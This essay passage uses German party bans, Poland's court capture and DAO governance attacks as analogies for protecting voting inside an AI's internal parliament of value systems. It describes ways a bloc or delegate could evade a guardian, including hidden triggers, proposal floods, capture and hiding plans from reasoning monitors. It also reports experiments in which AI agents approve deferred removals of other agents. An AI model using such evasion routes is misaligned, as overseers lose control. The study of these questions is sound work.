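Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". Only the government or one of the two houses of parliament can ask it to. Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) notes that the court has banned just two parties in its 75 years. In 1952 it banned the Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazis, and in 1956 the Communist Party. The Communists had won 2.2% of the vote at the previous federal election and had no seats in the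 Bundestag, but the judges thought they could ban a party even if it had no prospect of success.

Germany's Constitutional Court changed its test for banning parties in 2017, in a case about the National Democratic Party (NPD), a neo-Nazi party. The judges found that the NPD did want to replace the democratic order, but they refused to ban it because they saw no serious signs that it could succeed. Since then, a ban has required what the court calls potentiality: the party must have enough influence to make success at least possible, and must use that influence. The Communist Party, which the court banned in 1956, would probably have survived this test. Rijpkema's theory also supports sparing the NPD, since he thinks a government should wait until the danger from a party is greater than the harm a ban would do to democracy.

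The court also narrowed the "free democratic basic order", which a party must not oppose, to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. A party may therefore campaign for a constitutional monarchy or a centralised state, even though Article 79(3) forbids amendments that would abolish the republic or the federal system. One critic quoted by Suteu calls this "stunning", because it may allow a party to promote changes that nobody could lawfully make. But voters in a centralised constitutional monarchy can still remove their government, so the narrower test fits the self-correction argument better.

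Parliament responded to the NPD judgment by amending the Basic Law. The court can now withdraw public funding and tax breaks from a party that has forbidden aims but is too weak to ban. In January 2024 it withdrew them for six years from the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat. Some lawyers think the amendment violates the equal treatment of parties. A party that depends on public money may also find the loss almost as serious as a ban.

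#### The AfD

The dispute now concerns a strong party, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which started in 2013 as a small party opposed to the euro. The Straits Times' *German parties hunt for consensus candidate to block AfD's Siegmund* (2026) describes it as the country's strongest political force. In September 2026 it almost won an absolute majority in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt. On 7 December it was three votes short of the 42 it needed to elect Ulrich Siegmund state premier in the next day's vote. He would be the first AfD politician to lead a state.

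The courts haven't settled whether the AfD as a whole is extremist. Germany's domestic intelligence agency classified it as a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation in May 2025, and the AfD sued. In February 2026 a court in Cologne largely granted the party's request for temporary relief. The main hearing is due to begin on 10 March 2027, according to Bayerische Staatszeitung, a Bavarian weekly. Many conservative politicians don't want to consider a ban before then.

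Others think waiting is dangerous. In August, more than 1,000 lawyers and legal scholars called for immediate proceedings to ban the AfD, according to n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). But the federal and state interior ministers ended their meeting on 4 December without a joint decision, according to *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss*, a news agency report. Nobody has yet applied for a ban, though Alice Weidel, one of the AfD's leaders, expects an application in 2027, according to Märkische Oderzeitung's *Sie werden es probieren* (2026).

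The public is divided too. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, a running summary of the dispute, cites a May 2026 poll in which 47% opposed banning the AfD and 38% supported it. Boris Rhein, Hesse's premier, has warned that ban proceedings could take years and still fail. Markus Söder, the leader of Bavaria's conservative party, fears they could turn the AfD into a martyr.

### Too weak to ban, then too strong

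Rijpkema thinks it is too early to ban a party that has only just formed, and that its opponents should argue with it instead. But waiting until officials are counting the votes that may give it a majority is too late. Algeria's army cancelled an election in January 1992 after the Islamic Salvation Front had won the first round, and more than 100,000 people died in the civil war that followed.

There may be no good moment to ban a party between too early and too late. A ban is useful only if the party would otherwise have ended democracy and the ban prevents this. As a party grows, it becomes more likely to be able to end democracy, but a ban becomes less likely to stop it, because a large party has more supporters who could resist or regroup. Suppose any ban does 10% as much harm as ending democracy would. This figure and the others in the table are only illustrative.

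| Party's share of the vote | Chance it would end democracy | Chance a ban would prevent this | Expected benefit, as a share of the loss from ending democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| 45% | 60% | 10% | 6% |

Only the ban on the middle party does more good than harm. But banning a party with 25% of the vote takes away the choice of a quarter of the voters, so the harm may be well above 10%. There might then be no period when a ban makes sense. Even if there is one, nobody can be sure when it starts, because the German court hasn't said how large or how close to power a party must be before it can be banned.

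A growing party can also gain influence over the procedure for banning it. Each German state government casts votes in the upper house, one of the bodies that can apply for a ban. In October the sociologist Gerald Knaus said that supporters of an application were only three votes short there, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Tausende bei Demos für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). Saxony-Anhalt alone has four votes. Its present government doesn't support an application, but winning the state's support would be much harder under an AfD government.

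Experience elsewhere doesn't show clearly whether bans work. The political scientist Tim Bale asked whether a banned party would simply start again, or go underground and become more violent. In discussing these doubts, Rijpkema points to milder successors of Turkey's Welfare Party and Belgium's Vlaams Blok. He also notes that the leader of Batasuna, a Basque separatist party, started working towards peace after Spain banned the party.

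The first two examples look less encouraging now. Former Welfare Party politicians founded the party that has governed Turkey since 2002 and has since seriously damaged its democracy. The successor to Vlaams Blok came second in the Flemish election of 2024. The Czech Workers' Party had a replacement ready before the court banned it. Rijpkema therefore wants bans to cover successor parties, but he also wants other parties to welcome former members and discuss the issues that attracted them.

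By analogy, an internal parliament would face a sharper version of the same dilemma. If excluding a bloc takes two-thirds of the delegates, any bloc with 34 seats can block its own exclusion. The other delegates could exclude Bloc B, which has 30 seats and poses little danger. Bloc A would be safe from exclusion long before it had the 51 votes needed to end voting by simple majority.

A bloc's size is also a poor guide to its danger under some voting methods. The NPD posed no threat as long as it lost every vote. But under proportional chances voting, even a bloc of five delegates would probably end the parliament before long if it could propose abolition in every session, so it would easily meet the German court's test of potentiality.

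Abolition might also be permanent. If an AI could end voting forever, the loss might be so large that even a one-in-a-million risk of it would outweigh the harm of excluding a small bloc. Almost any unusual value system might then look too dangerous to admit, which is a reason to look for protections that do much less harm than exclusion.

### Barring a value system, a delegate or a motion

Barring a value system is the closest equivalent to a party ban, and it does the most damage. If the parliament removed all 55 of A's delegates, 45 would remain, and B's 30 would be exactly two-thirds of them. B alone could then end voting, even under the two-thirds rule. The AI would also lose A's views on every other subject. And it might soon give credence to a slightly different version of A, so someone would have to decide how much a value system must change before it counts as new.

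If a parliament bars only a delegate, the value system keeps its seats and another delegate fills them. A German proposal to act against only part of the AfD is a loose parallel. Defence minister Boris Pistorius and Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, want proceedings that focus on four eastern state branches, and they don't expect a ban on the whole party, according to n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). In an AI, barring a delegate makes sense when the fault lies with the delegate and not the values it represents. Suppose a delegate is a language model trained to speak for A, but it has learned to seek power that A's values don't call for. The parliament could replace it with a better representative and leave A with 55 seats. This wouldn't help if ending voting followed from A's values, because an accurate replacement would make the same motion.

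Barring a motion leaves every bloc its seats and stops only the attempt to end voting. Van den Bergh's argument supports this most directly, because opinions and parties can change, but a democracy can't correct a decision to end voting. States often can't rely on barring motions alone, because a party that has won power may also control the police and the army, so they may have to act before it wins. In an AI, a program might be able to reject a motion before it takes effect. If so, step 5 of the argument would justify refusing the motion but no longer justify banning the delegates who proposed it.

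| What the parliament bars | German parallel | Effect on bloc A's 55 seats | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value system | Ban on a whole party | A loses them all, and B may become dominant | A similar value system replaces it |
| A delegate | Action against part of a party | A keeps them, with a different representative | Abolition follows from the values themselves |
| A motion | Eternity clause | A keeps them and can win every other vote | Nobody recognises the motion for what it is |

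Germany has also prepared for an AfD state government with measures short of a ban. Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the interior ministers have abolished the unanimity rule at their conference, so a single AfD minister could no longer block a decision. The Bundestag has passed a bill that would let the intelligence services limit cooperation with a state if there were signs of a serious threat to security. By analogy, the AI's parliament could let A vote on everything it votes on now but deny it access to the program that counts the votes. A would then have one fewer way to end voting. But A could abuse this kind of measure too, by denying B information it needed to vote well.

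### When a value system sincerely opposes voting

If a parliament excluded every bloc that would end voting given the chance, it might have no delegates left. In the earlier winner-takes-all example, whichever side was ahead gained by ending voting, so B and C would have the same incentive as A if they took the lead.

Excluding only value systems that openly say voting should end would punish honesty, because a sincere opponent of voting would lose its seats while an opportunist that hid its plans would keep them. If the AI could read its delegates' reasoning, it could catch some of the opportunists, but delegates that knew this might learn to hide their plans in their reasoning too.

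Sincere opponents may also have good reasons. Some might believe that repeated votes waste everyone's resources and that the delegates should agree on a single permanent plan. Others might believe that a particular authority has a right to rule. If the AI gives one of these views 20% credence but excludes its delegates, it treats the view as certainly false on every question the view covers, which defeats the purpose of a parliament designed for moral uncertainty.

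The parliament could instead let the view's delegates argue for ending voting, and let them vote on every other question. Their criticism might improve the parliament. For example, if they showed that separate votes were making every bloc worse off, the others might agree to bundle more decisions together.

Opponents of voting still have a real grievance, because no amount of evidence would let them close the parliament. Even if the AI's credence in their view rose to 99%, their 99 delegates could only pass the same policies in every session. That would be a small loss for many value systems, but a larger one for a view that considers voting itself wrong, since every session would be a new wrong.

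Nitzschner raises a related objection to Rijpkema's theory. Once a country decides that an institution is essential to democracy, it may treat anyone who wants to replace that institution as an enemy. Only gradual reforms then remain possible. Rijpkema accepts that a state may act against opponents of voting, while Nitzschner thinks even the most basic institutions should stay open to debate.

An internal parliament could partly answer this objection by allowing temporary experiments. For instance, its delegates might hand all decisions to a single authority for ten sessions, as long as they could revoke that power at any time and the old rules returned automatically afterwards. Opponents of voting could then gather evidence for their view. They still couldn't make the change permanent, so the parliament wouldn't be neutral about its own existence, but it would remain open to every value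 system on other questions.

Excluding whole value systems makes a parliament less pluralist, and how much less depends on how many seats they held. If they held three seats out of 100, the remaining delegates would still represent nearly everything the AI found plausible. If the parliament excluded bloc A, only B and C would have a say in what the AI did, even though the AI would think A's values more likely than not to be correct.

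## Who decides that a motion would end voting?

Barring a motion does less harm than barring a value system, but somebody first has to recognise that the motion would end voting. A guardian, which may be a court, official or program, decides whether delegates may pass a motion. It can fail because an abolition motion looks like ordinary business, or because the majority it should restrain has taken control of it.

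Preventing both failures at once is hard. If the guardian is a short checklist, anyone can see whether it was followed, but bloc A can write a motion that ends voting without violating any item. A guardian with wide discretion might catch such a motion, but a bloc would also gain more by capturing that guardian.

### Motions that don't do what they say

A DAO proposal usually includes a description for members to read and a program that runs if they approve it. Most members can't read the program, so they rely on the description. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describe how someone exploited this in the Pepe Cash DAO. According to the description, which closely followed that of an earlier, honest proposal, two-thirds of one wallet's tokens would move to a marketing wallet. The program instead sent a huge number of tokens to an address the proposer controlled. Cai and colleagues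 count at least 33 documented attacks on DAO governance since 2016. Mismatches of this kind were central to 26 of them, with losses of about $201 million.

An attack on Tornado Cash in May 2023 came closer to abolishing voting. Tornado Cash is a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, and its token holders vote on changes to it. They approved a proposal whose program could delete itself. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, the attacker then deleted the program and replaced it with a malicious one. The Defiant's *Hackers Steal $1M From Tornado Cash, Then Propose to Fix Governance Takeover* reports that this gave the attacker 1.2 million votes against about 700,000 legitimate ones, or 63% of the total, which was enough to pass any proposal alone.

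Queensland's government had also won a vote by adding members, but everyone knew what the new members were for. At Tornado Cash, even a careful reader of the program might have noticed only that it could delete itself. So a guardian would have to check a motion again just before it took effect, to make sure nobody had changed it since the vote.

The attacker sold most of the 483,000 stolen tokens, then proposed giving control back. The proposal passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favour and none against, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). As in Denmark in 1848, voting returned because the person who had taken control chose to give it up.

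Cai and colleagues built a tool to catch mismatches between a proposal's description and its actions before the proposal takes effect. The tool runs the proposal on a copy of the blockchain, from submission to execution, and lists every action the proposal takes. A language model must then find words in the description that justify each action. Vague words aren't enough for risky actions such as a change of ownership. The tool caught 98.3% of mismatches, and 81.7% of its alarms were correct. A model that was simply asked whether the description and the actions matched caught only 46.6% of mismatches.

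The tool was less effective against attackers who knew something about it and kept rewriting their descriptions, but it still stopped about 80% of their attacks. That isn't enough if bloc A can keep trying. If each new version of a motion had a 20% chance of getting through, A would have about an 89% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

The tool also checks only whether a description matches the actions, so it would find no mismatch if A openly proposed launching its self-copying probes.

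### A removal that happens later

A test run can also miss what a motion does if the effect depends on something that hasn't happened yet. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, studied how AI agents vote on laws like this. In the experiment, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs seven fish per round to survive, and the fish they leave double in number, up to the lake's capacity. When the capacity is 100, a full lake can supply 50 fish per round, and the agents need only 35. In the harshest setting the capacity falls to 56, so the lake can supply only 28 fish per round, enough for four agents.

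The agents discuss what to do and write laws as short programs. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the game. Software first runs each law on a copy of the game and sends the law back if it breaks the basic rules, for example by creating fish from nothing. The agents then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of what changed in the test run. If a majority votes yes, the law runs in every later round until the agents repeal it.

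Rehm tried eight language models from four companies, using one model for all five agents in each game. When fish were plentiful, making laws raised the share of games that ended without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. In the harshest setting, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%. The agents often proposed removing someone but rarely agreed to it. Such laws passed 1.6% of the time when the test run named the agent to be removed, and 7.1% of the time when the removal depended on a condition that hadn't yet occurred.

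Those laws may have differed in other ways, so Rehm took one law from one of the games and changed as little of it as possible. Under this law, if the stock of fish falls to a certain level, each agent may catch only what it needs, and any agent that can't get enough has to leave. With a high trigger level, an agent was removed at once, and the preview showed which one. With a low trigger level, the removal would happen only in a later crisis, and the preview showed no changes. Rehm also wrote a version that helped the struggling agent instead of removing it. The eight models cast 2,382 usable votes, including some on a fifth version described below.

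| What the law does to the struggling agent | Yes votes if it acts at once | Yes votes if it acts later |
|---|---|---|
| Removes it | 8.3% | 54.7% |
| Helps it | 60.1% | 63.0% |

Removing an agent instead of helping it lowered support for the law by about 52 percentage points when the removal was immediate, but by only about 8 when it was deferred.

The table shows the share of individual votes, not of laws passed. If five agents voted independently at these rates, the immediate removal would win a majority about 0.5% of the time and the deferred removal about 59%. Agents running on the same model probably don't vote independently, so the real gap could be smaller.

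The summary mentioned the removal in both versions, and two-thirds of those voting on the deferred law mentioned it when they explained their votes, so they weren't simply failing to notice it. When Rehm showed them the full program instead of the summary, 80% mentioned it. Support fell to 35.4% for the deferred removal and 4.2% for the immediate one, so the deferred law was still about eight times as popular. The fifth version, which deferred the removal but truthfully stated who the victim would be, got 32.6% support, so the warning closed a little less than half of the gap.

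In a follow-up, Rehm separated the effect of the name from that of the delay. When no victim was named, 15% of votes favoured an immediate removal and 55% favoured a deferred one. Naming the victim of a deferred removal reduced support from 53.8% to 15.3% when the victim was the voter, but only from 56.1% to 50.6% when it was someone else. The models also differed greatly. In the main replay, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the immediate removal all 60 times and approved the deferred one all 60 times, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected both nearly every time.

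#### Would delegates vote away their own votes?

An agent that leaves the game also loses its vote, so Rehm's law resembles a motion to remove rival delegates. Similarly, bloc A could propose that any value system whose credence falls below 10% permanently loses its delegates. Bloc C has 15 seats today, so a preview of the motion would show no change, and C might vote for a rule that later removes its delegates.

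But Rehm didn't test whether agents would end voting. The agents could change who belonged to the group, but they couldn't change the majority rule or abolish voting. They also didn't represent rival value systems, and removing one of them could save the others from starvation, so they had a reason to agree, which C wouldn't have. The replay used only one law, and the voters couldn't discuss it or remember earlier rounds. Delegates might be much more careful with a motion that took away everyone's future votes, or they might treat it as one more distant risk.

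Even so, accurate information may not be enough. Many of Rehm's voters described the removal in their own words and approved it anyway, so a guardian that could only warn C about the 10% rule might not stop C from voting for it.

### Can a program recognise every abolition motion?

A better preview would run each motion under many imagined futures instead of only the present. In one of them, C would have five seats, and everyone would see the 10% rule remove its delegates. But A could choose a trigger that no test is likely to hit, such as a particular 20-digit number appearing in the AI's records.

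More testing can't fully solve this. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it would ever do a certain thing, such as delete the delegates' votes. A guardian can get around this by rejecting every motion that it can't prove safe, but it would also reject many harmless motions. The delegates could reduce this problem by writing their motions in a restricted language that made the proofs easier, but the language would limit what they could ask the AI to do.

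A proof also needs an exact definition of ending voting. Removing a delegate is fairly easy to define, but an act that leaves later votes with nothing to decide is much harder. For example, whether the parliament could recall a probe depends on the probe's engines and fuel, so the guardian would have to account for the physical world as well as the program.

The guardian would also have to consider motions together. Suppose it lets each session commit up to 10% of the AI's remaining resources irreversibly. If A uses the whole allowance every time, less than a tenth of the resources will be left after 22 sessions. Each motion would be within the limit, but together they would leave later majorities with little to decide. To prevent this, the guardian would have to judge when a series of ordinary decisions has gone too far, and delegates will disagree about that.

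### How Poland's government took over its court

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had this kind of discretion over the country's laws. The lower house of parliament elects its 15 judges for nine-year terms. In October 2015, shortly before an election, the outgoing parliament chose five new judges, although only three seats would become vacant during its term. The Law and Justice party then won a majority, but far short of the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution.

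President Andrzej Duda, who came from the same party, refused to swear in any of the five. The new parliament declared their election void and elected five judges of its own. Duda swore in four of them in the middle of the night, hours before the Tribunal ruled that the old parliament had validly filled three of the seats. The Tribunal's president then barred the three new judges elected to those seats from hearing cases, which left 12 judges at work.

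Parliament responded with an ordinary law that required the Tribunal to hear most cases with at least 13 judges, to strike down laws only by a two-thirds majority, and to take cases in order of arrival. Only 12 judges were at work, so the Tribunal couldn't reach 13 without admitting one of the disputed judges. In March 2016 the 12 judges struck down the new law without following its rules, and the government refused to publish their judgment. When the Tribunal president's term ended that December, Duda appointed a successor who let the three disputed judges sit. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that a bench that included one of them was not a lawful court.

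Law and Justice did all this without changing the constitution, which left the Tribunal's procedure to ordinary law. Its supporters could also point out that the previous majority had tried to fill two seats too many. Elections continued after the capture of the court, and the party lost power in 2023. But for years the Tribunal was much less likely to stop a government that wanted to end voting.

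*SoK* reports that attackers have used floods of proposals to hide malicious ones from a DAO's members, for example at Synthetify, whose DAO had been inactive for months. By analogy, if a simple majority can change the guardian's procedure, bloc A might need only its 55 votes to disable the guardian. It could require the guardian to consider motions in order of arrival and let any motion take effect after one session unless the guardian had rejected it. A could then submit thousands of trivial motions, followed by one that ends voting, which would take effect long before the guardian reached it.

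### What Germany wrote into its constitution

Germany had a similar gap. The Basic Law said little about how the Federal Constitutional Court was organised, so a simple majority in the Bundestag could have added judges or shortened their terms. In December 2024 the Bundestag voted 600 to 69 for an amendment, proposed by the governing parties and the conservative opposition, that closed much of this gap. The Basic Law now provides for 16 judges in two chambers, with a single 12-year term and a retirement age of 68. It also lets the court write its own rules of procedure and makes its decisions binding on other state bodies.

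Long terms protect the court because a new majority has to wait for vacancies. If the eight terms in a chamber are evenly spaced, a seat opens every 18 months. A party that could choose every new judge would then need six to seven and a half years to fill five of the eight seats, while a Bundestag normally lasts four years. The equivalent in an internal parliament would be a guardian whose term outlasts most majorities. A majority in the earlier example lasts ten sessions on average, so a guardian appointed for ten sessions would offer little protection.

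The amendment didn't include the rule that electing a judge takes two-thirds of the votes. That rule is still in an ordinary law, so a simple majority could lower the threshold and then fill each vacancy alone. Queensland's two-thirds rule had the same weakness.

One reason to leave the two-thirds requirement out of the constitution was that it would let a party with just over a third of the seats block every appointment for as long as it liked. The amendment reduces this danger by keeping judges in office until their successors arrive, and by allowing a law under which one house of parliament can choose a judge if the other fails to do so in time. Any internal parliament would face the same choice. If a simple majority appoints the guardian, A controls the guardian. If appointments need two-thirds, A or a combination of smaller blocs can leave the post empty, and somebody must decide what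 happens then.

### Delays and vetoes

Many DAOs have added a simpler safeguard, a delay between the vote and its execution. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 DAOs that control large sums of money. In half of them, members vote directly on the blockchain, and in nearly all of these anyone can execute a proposal once it has passed. Nine have no delay. The others wait between one and three days so that people who dislike the result can take their money out first.

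Delegates can't take their share of an AI and leave, so a delay helps B and C only if somebody can use the time to stop the motion. In 11 of the DAOs that vote on the blockchain, a veto authority can cancel a proposal before it takes effect. The authority is usually a small group of trusted people, several of whom must sign. DAOs that vote off the blockchain also rely on trusted people, who can veto a result by not carrying it out.

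Some evidence suggests that vetoes help. Pahari and colleagues looked at ten attacks in which someone acquired enough tokens to win a vote. Five failed, and in all five a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. At Venus, for example, most of the votes favoured a proposal to take control of the treasury, but the veto holder cancelled it. At Yuan Finance, however, an attack succeeded because the veto holder did nothing. The sample is small, and DAOs with a veto may also be better run in other ways.

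Compound, a large lending service, had no veto holder in July 2024. A group of token holders tried three times to pass the same kind of proposal. The first two attempts failed, and fewer people voted against each new one, probably because they expected it to fail too. On the third attempt, 82% of the yes votes arrived in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal won by fewer than 50,000 votes out of more than 1.3 million. The group dropped the proposal before it took effect, in return for a plan to share some of Compound's income with token holders. The delay before it took effect helped mainly by giving both sides time to bargain. Compound then appointed a veto holder.

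A veto is safer to give than the power to make decisions, because a veto holder can't pass motions. If the AI's guardian can only cancel motions, it can't transfer the AI to bloc A by itself. It could still halt the parliament by cancelling every budget, or protect itself by cancelling every attempt to replace it. Limiting the veto to abolition motions doesn't remove this danger, since the guardian decides which motions count as abolition motions.

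### A separation of powers for AI agents

Delegates could write the guardian's rules themselves, but they might not make the guardian strong enough. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six AI agents propose and vote on their own rules in three kinds of game. In 30 runs, no group proposed that members accept a loss to punish others, although an automated search from outside found such a rule for a game about contributing to a shared pool. In that game, the rules imposed from outside scored 0.472 on a measure of stability, against 0.376 for the agents' own. When the researchers changed the game so that contributing destroyed value, the imposed rules still forced everyone to contribute and scored 0.477, against 0.536 for rules the agents had written for the new situation. All the agents used one model, so other agents may be less reluctant to punish.

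*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a government with three branches for AI agents that belong to different owners and work together. The agents make laws about which tasks to do and how, ordinary software carries the laws out, and humans settle disputes and punish the owners of agents that misbehave. Only humans can change the constitution or the rules for making laws, so the agents have no lawful way to abolish their own votes.

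After the agents approve a law, a program checks it against the constitution. It checks the budget, whether the agents have the necessary skills, whether the tasks fit together and whether the law respects the division between the branches. Another program then fills in a standard template instead of writing new code, and a final check confirms that the result matches what the agents approved. These steps would make a trick like the one at Tornado Cash much harder. But the constitutional check does not test whether a law would leave later votes with nothing to decide. A probe launch could pass if it stayed within the budget and the agents had the skills for it.

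The human branch, a panel of at least five people, can freeze agents and amend the constitution, so it is the obvious target for capture. Each member pays a deposit that they can lose for misconduct. In a panel of seven, each deposit would be a seventh of the value of the agents' project. Ruan and Zhang assume that a briber would have to cover the deposits of two-thirds of the panel, rounded up, which means five people and about 71% of the project's value. They conclude that bribery would be irrational, but that follows only if the briber can't gain more than 71% of the project's value. Permanent control of a powerful AI would be worth far more than any single project, so if a similar panel oversaw the parliament, the deposits would have to be enormous to deter bloc A's supporters from bribing it.

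Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that their system has no defence if the human panel is compromised and most of the agents are hostile. They also assume that the programs that run the debates and write up the laws are trustworthy, so their analysis doesn't cover capture through those programs.

The system remains largely untested. When Ruan and Zhang described it in April 2026, they had run only small pilots with five agents and simplified contracts. They had planned experiments with up to 1,000 agents and published 25 predictions in advance, but had no results yet.

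### Keeping a copy of the first guardian

A more capable AI could act as the guardian. William MacAskill, a philosopher, describes how this might work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay that builds on *AGI and Lock-in*. A government that dominated the world could train an AI to understand a constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. The government would give this AI power over the police and the military, or design their machines to obey the constitution and consult the AI when the text was unclear. It would also keep copies of the AI in several places. Later versions would keep learning, and the original could be reloaded at any time to check that their goals hadn't changed. MacAskill compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton in person what the United States Constitution means.

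Such a guardian would be much better than a checklist at recognising abolition motions. It could understand that voting is pointless once the probes have claimed everything, even if no rule mentions probes. The stored original would also help against gradual change. Suppose bloc A submits thousands of motions, each taking slightly more power from later sessions than the one before. A guardian that learns from its own decisions might come to treat such motions as normal. The original hasn't seen any of them, so it might object to a motion that the updated guardian would allow.

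However, the original can't correct its own mistakes. Suppose it wrongly allows one abolition motion in 100. Three guardians with the same error rate but independent mistakes would all allow the same motion only about once in a million cases. Three copies of the original would make the same mistakes, so they would still allow one in 100. If the designers gave the original a slightly wrong goal, every check against the original would preserve the error.

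The original's knowledge also goes out of date. Someone would have to explain data centres to Madison and Hamilton before they could rule on one, and that person could influence their ruling. Bloc A might similarly get a motion past the original by controlling what the original learns about a new technology. The parliament could update the original, but each update brings back some of the drift that the stored copy was meant to reveal. The rules that Niranjani and colleagues imposed failed for a related reason, since nobody had adapted them to the new game.

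MacAskill's plan doesn't solve the problem of capture either. Somebody has to choose the constitution, train the original, store the copies and decide what happens when the original disagrees with a later version. If the delegates can do these things by simple majority, A can train a new "original" that approves of its plans. If the guardian does them itself and also controls the AI's machines, A probably can't capture it, but the guardian can then end the parliament whenever it likes, and the delegates have to trust that its designers made no serious mistake.

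Forethought's essay also describes a version for two countries that don't trust each other. They would agree on a treaty, build AI systems to enforce it, and verify that all the police and military machines on both sides were loyal to it. This depends on people learning to read an AI's goals from its internal workings far more reliably than they can now. Similarly, each bloc's supporters outside the AI could keep a copy of the guardian. If A's supporters altered theirs, the others could show that it no longer matched. They would still need some way to make the AI obey the unaltered copies, a kind of power that Poland's judges lacked when the government refused to publish their ruling.

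## Is permanent protection of voting itself a form of lock-in?

Suppose an internal parliament had a perfect guardian that blocked every motion to abolish voting and that no bloc could capture. The delegates of the first session would then have decided for all later delegates that voting must continue. By session 10,000, the parliament might consist of value systems that nobody had thought of in the first session. Even if all 100 delegates wanted to stop voting, the guardian would block the motion.

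The main argument for protecting voting is that people make mistakes about values and need a way to correct them. But the belief that voting should continue is also a belief about values. If the delegates can be wrong about other values, they can be wrong about this one, and a permanent clause would prevent them from correcting the mistake.

### Binding later generations

Thomas Jefferson raised the general objection in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He thought the earth belongs to the living, so one generation has no right to bind the next. He calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. He didn't think a right of repeal was enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a majority from using it.

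Delegates in an AI don't die, so a "generation" would have to mean something else. If a random 5% of the seats passed to other value systems after each session, just over half of the seats would have changed hands at least once after 14 sessions. By analogy with Jefferson's argument, a clause from the first session would have lost its authority by then.

Madison replied that if a constitution kept expiring, there would be gaps in which nobody knew what the law was. He also thought that people tacitly accept the laws they leave in force. Even majority rule depends on such acceptance, since nobody asks each new member of a society to agree to it. The delegates in session 14 would also have to accept an inherited voting method, because they need one before they can vote on anything, including the voting method itself.

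Defenders of permanent rules often compare them to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), thinks this comparison misses what constitutions do. Ulysses knew that the song would impair his judgement. Waldron instead imagines a woman called Bridget, who commits to a religious faith after long hesitation. She gives a friend the keys to her theology library and tells the friend never to return them. Months later she has serious doubts and asks for the keys. A friend who refuses is taking sides between two of Bridget's considered opinions, rather than protecting her from weakness.

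A motion to end voting could resemble either case. If bloc A wants to abolish voting only because it is ahead, it is giving in to a temptation the delegates could have foreseen. If the delegates have changed their minds after studying the matter for a thousand sessions, they are more like Bridget. A clause that forbids abolition outright would block the motion in both situations.

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues in *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007) that the power to change the law is central to democracy, because people who govern themselves must be able to act on what they learn. In 431 BC, for example, the Athenians set aside 1,000 talents and made it a capital offence to propose spending them on anything except defence against a naval attack on the city. When their ally Chios revolted in 412 BC, they needed the money for another purpose, so they lifted the penalty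 and spent it.

Schwartzberg also warns that an unchangeable rule doesn't prevent change, because judges keep reinterpreting it. The power to change the rule moves from voters to judges. In the AI's parliament, that power would move to the guardian.

### Limits that keep later choices open

Stephen Holmes, another political theorist, defended some inherited limits in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). People who inherit a working procedure can start governing at once, without first agreeing on how to decide. And a constitution can give power to all future majorities only by limiting what each may do. Jefferson's own principle seems to require such a limit, because if no session may bind the next, then no session may take away the next session's vote.

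Holmes's reply justifies only rules that keep later choices possible, and these rules exclude few choices compared with those they keep. Suppose the long-term future depends on ten yes-or-no questions about what the AI does, and on an eleventh about whether its parliament keeps voting. Permanent voting leaves 1,024 of the 2,048 combinations possible, while abolishing voting and adopting a fixed plan leaves one. Both count as lock-in under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, but permanent voting fixes only the way decisions are made.

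This count makes voting look somewhat better than it is. Some of the 1,024 futures would be very unlikely under any voting method, such as those that only a small and uncompromising bloc wants. And under a value system in which voting itself is wrong, the eleventh question matters more than the other ten.

Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery supports Holmes up to a point, since selling themselves would end all their later choices. But critics of permanent voting can quote the same passage of *On Liberty* (1859). Mill adds that people bound to one another should be free to release one another when no third party is concerned. He also doubts that any agreement, except perhaps one about money, should be impossible to take back. A promise to keep voting for ever looks like the kind of agreement Mill thinks people should be able to take back.

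The political theorist Jon Elster helped to popularise the Ulysses comparison in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he accepted the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's criticism that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. On this view, a majority that writes a constitution may be using it mainly to bind its rivals and successors.

### Hungary's entrenched laws

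Hungary's Fidesz party did much of this after 2010. It governed with a two-thirds majority for 14 years in all, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026). *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) describes how it used that majority. The constitution it wrote reserves about 35 subjects for "cardinal laws", which take a two-thirds vote to pass or change. These subjects included taxes and family policy as well as constitutional matters. Fidesz also gave its appointees long terms, such as 12 years for constitutional judges. None of this restrained Fidesz while it held two-thirds of the seats, but it would have severely restrained a successor with an ordinary majority.

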